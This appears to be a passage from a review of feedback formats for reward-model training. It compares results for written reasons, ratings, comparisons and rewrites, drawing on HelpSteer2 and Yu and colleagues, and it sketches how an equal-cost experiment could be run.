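The HelpSteer2 study is the closest match among the tests with human labels, because the same annotators rated, compared and explained their preferences on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues found that ratings and strength-weighted comparisons did about equally well. They also trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the annotators' reasons before naming the preferred response. The table compares the RewardBench results of this method with those of simpler training.

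| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the reason, then the verdict | 88.1% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Write only a sentence with the verdict | 88.4% | 78.7% | 93.4% | 85.3% |
| Name only the winner | 90.0% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| Output a score (plain Bradley–Terry) | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |

Giving reasons lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points compared with naming only the winner. It raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Chat-Hard, the category most like the training data, but lowered it in the other three categories, by 1.7 points on ordinary chat, 2.2 on safety and 6.0 on reasoning. The annotators' comments on general questions may have been a poor guide to safety and reasoning. Training on up to three reasons per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1% to 88.1%, so a variety of reasons seems to help.

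This is little benefit for so much writing, but the training method may partly explain it. Training a model to imitate a 30-word reason rewards it for predicting every word, though only a few of those words bear on the verdict. The 2026 methods that reward a model for finding the same faults as people also used reasons from NVIDIA's annotators, and they outperformed training on verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues also had only about 6,800 training pairs, and they caution that a larger dataset or reasons in a more structured form could give a different result.

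Extra ratings didn't improve accuracy on this test either. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4%, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%. The other four ratings made more work for the annotators, though they may be useful for explaining a score.

Comparisons captured some information that the ratings missed. The two formats mostly overlapped, since the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. But when both responses got the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Someone who has just read and rated both responses can probably add a comparison in a few seconds.

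### Asking for reasons only where they help

A developer could save time by collecting the slower formats for only some pairs. In the example with long responses, asking for a reason on every pair adds 38% to the annotator's time, while asking for one on a quarter of the pairs adds 9%. ReCouPLe kept most of its advantage on a simple robot task with reasons on only a quarter of the pairs.

Yu and colleagues chose a format for each prompt according to how uncertain Vicuna was about its answer. They first collected all three formats for 500 separate prompts and calculated the information gain of each:

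gain = H(current model's preference) − H(ideal model's preference).

If the current model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being better, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If an ideal model would give the better one a 95% chance, the ideal model's uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. Critiques had a slight advantage on prompts where Vicuna was most confident, rewrites did best in the middle, and comparisons did best where it was least confident. This is probably because Vicuna could fix its own answer when it was close to producing the right one, while its two answers to harder prompts differed enough for a comparison to be informative.

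Matching formats to prompts in this way gave the best results in the table above. With DPO, the chosen assignment received an average score of 1.01 from a reward model called OpenAssist, compared with 0.80 for comparisons alone and 0.67 for the reverse assignment. But Yu and colleagues had also used OpenAssist to estimate the ideal model's preferences, so its scores may favour their rule. The human evaluation is better evidence. Six researchers compared answers to 300 prompts and preferred those from the chosen assignment 51.4% of the time and those from comparisons alone 19.1% of the time.

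The rule may not suit human annotators. GPT-3.5 can rewrite an answer almost as cheaply as it can compare two, whereas a person might take ten times as long to rewrite one as to compare two. With people, it might be better to ask for reasons on pairs where annotators are likely to disagree, since a bare choice is least reliable there. These pairs are hard to identify in advance. In the 2026 survey, predictions based on the text of the responses explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement in multilingual data, 1.5% in code and 0.6% in general questions. Waiting for two annotators to disagree and then asking both for their reasons would be more reliable, though each would have to return to the pair.

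### What an equal-cost test would need

None of these head-to-head tests gave each format the same budget. Metz and colleagues used the same number of labels for each format, and Yu and colleagues used the same number of prompts. Wang and colleagues used the same pairs for every format, but each annotator gave feedback in all the formats in turn, so the study can't show what any one format would have cost by itself.

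A fair test could randomly assign annotators from one pool to different formats and give each group the same paid hours. The comparison group would label more pairs, while the other groups would write more about fewer pairs. Each format would then need a training method that uses all the information it contains, and the budget should include computation. People should judge the final models by both comparisons and ratings, because Bansal and colleagues found that the choice between them can change which training format looks better. The web-page experiment with extracts did part of this by measuring both time and label accuracy, but no one trained a reward model on the labels.
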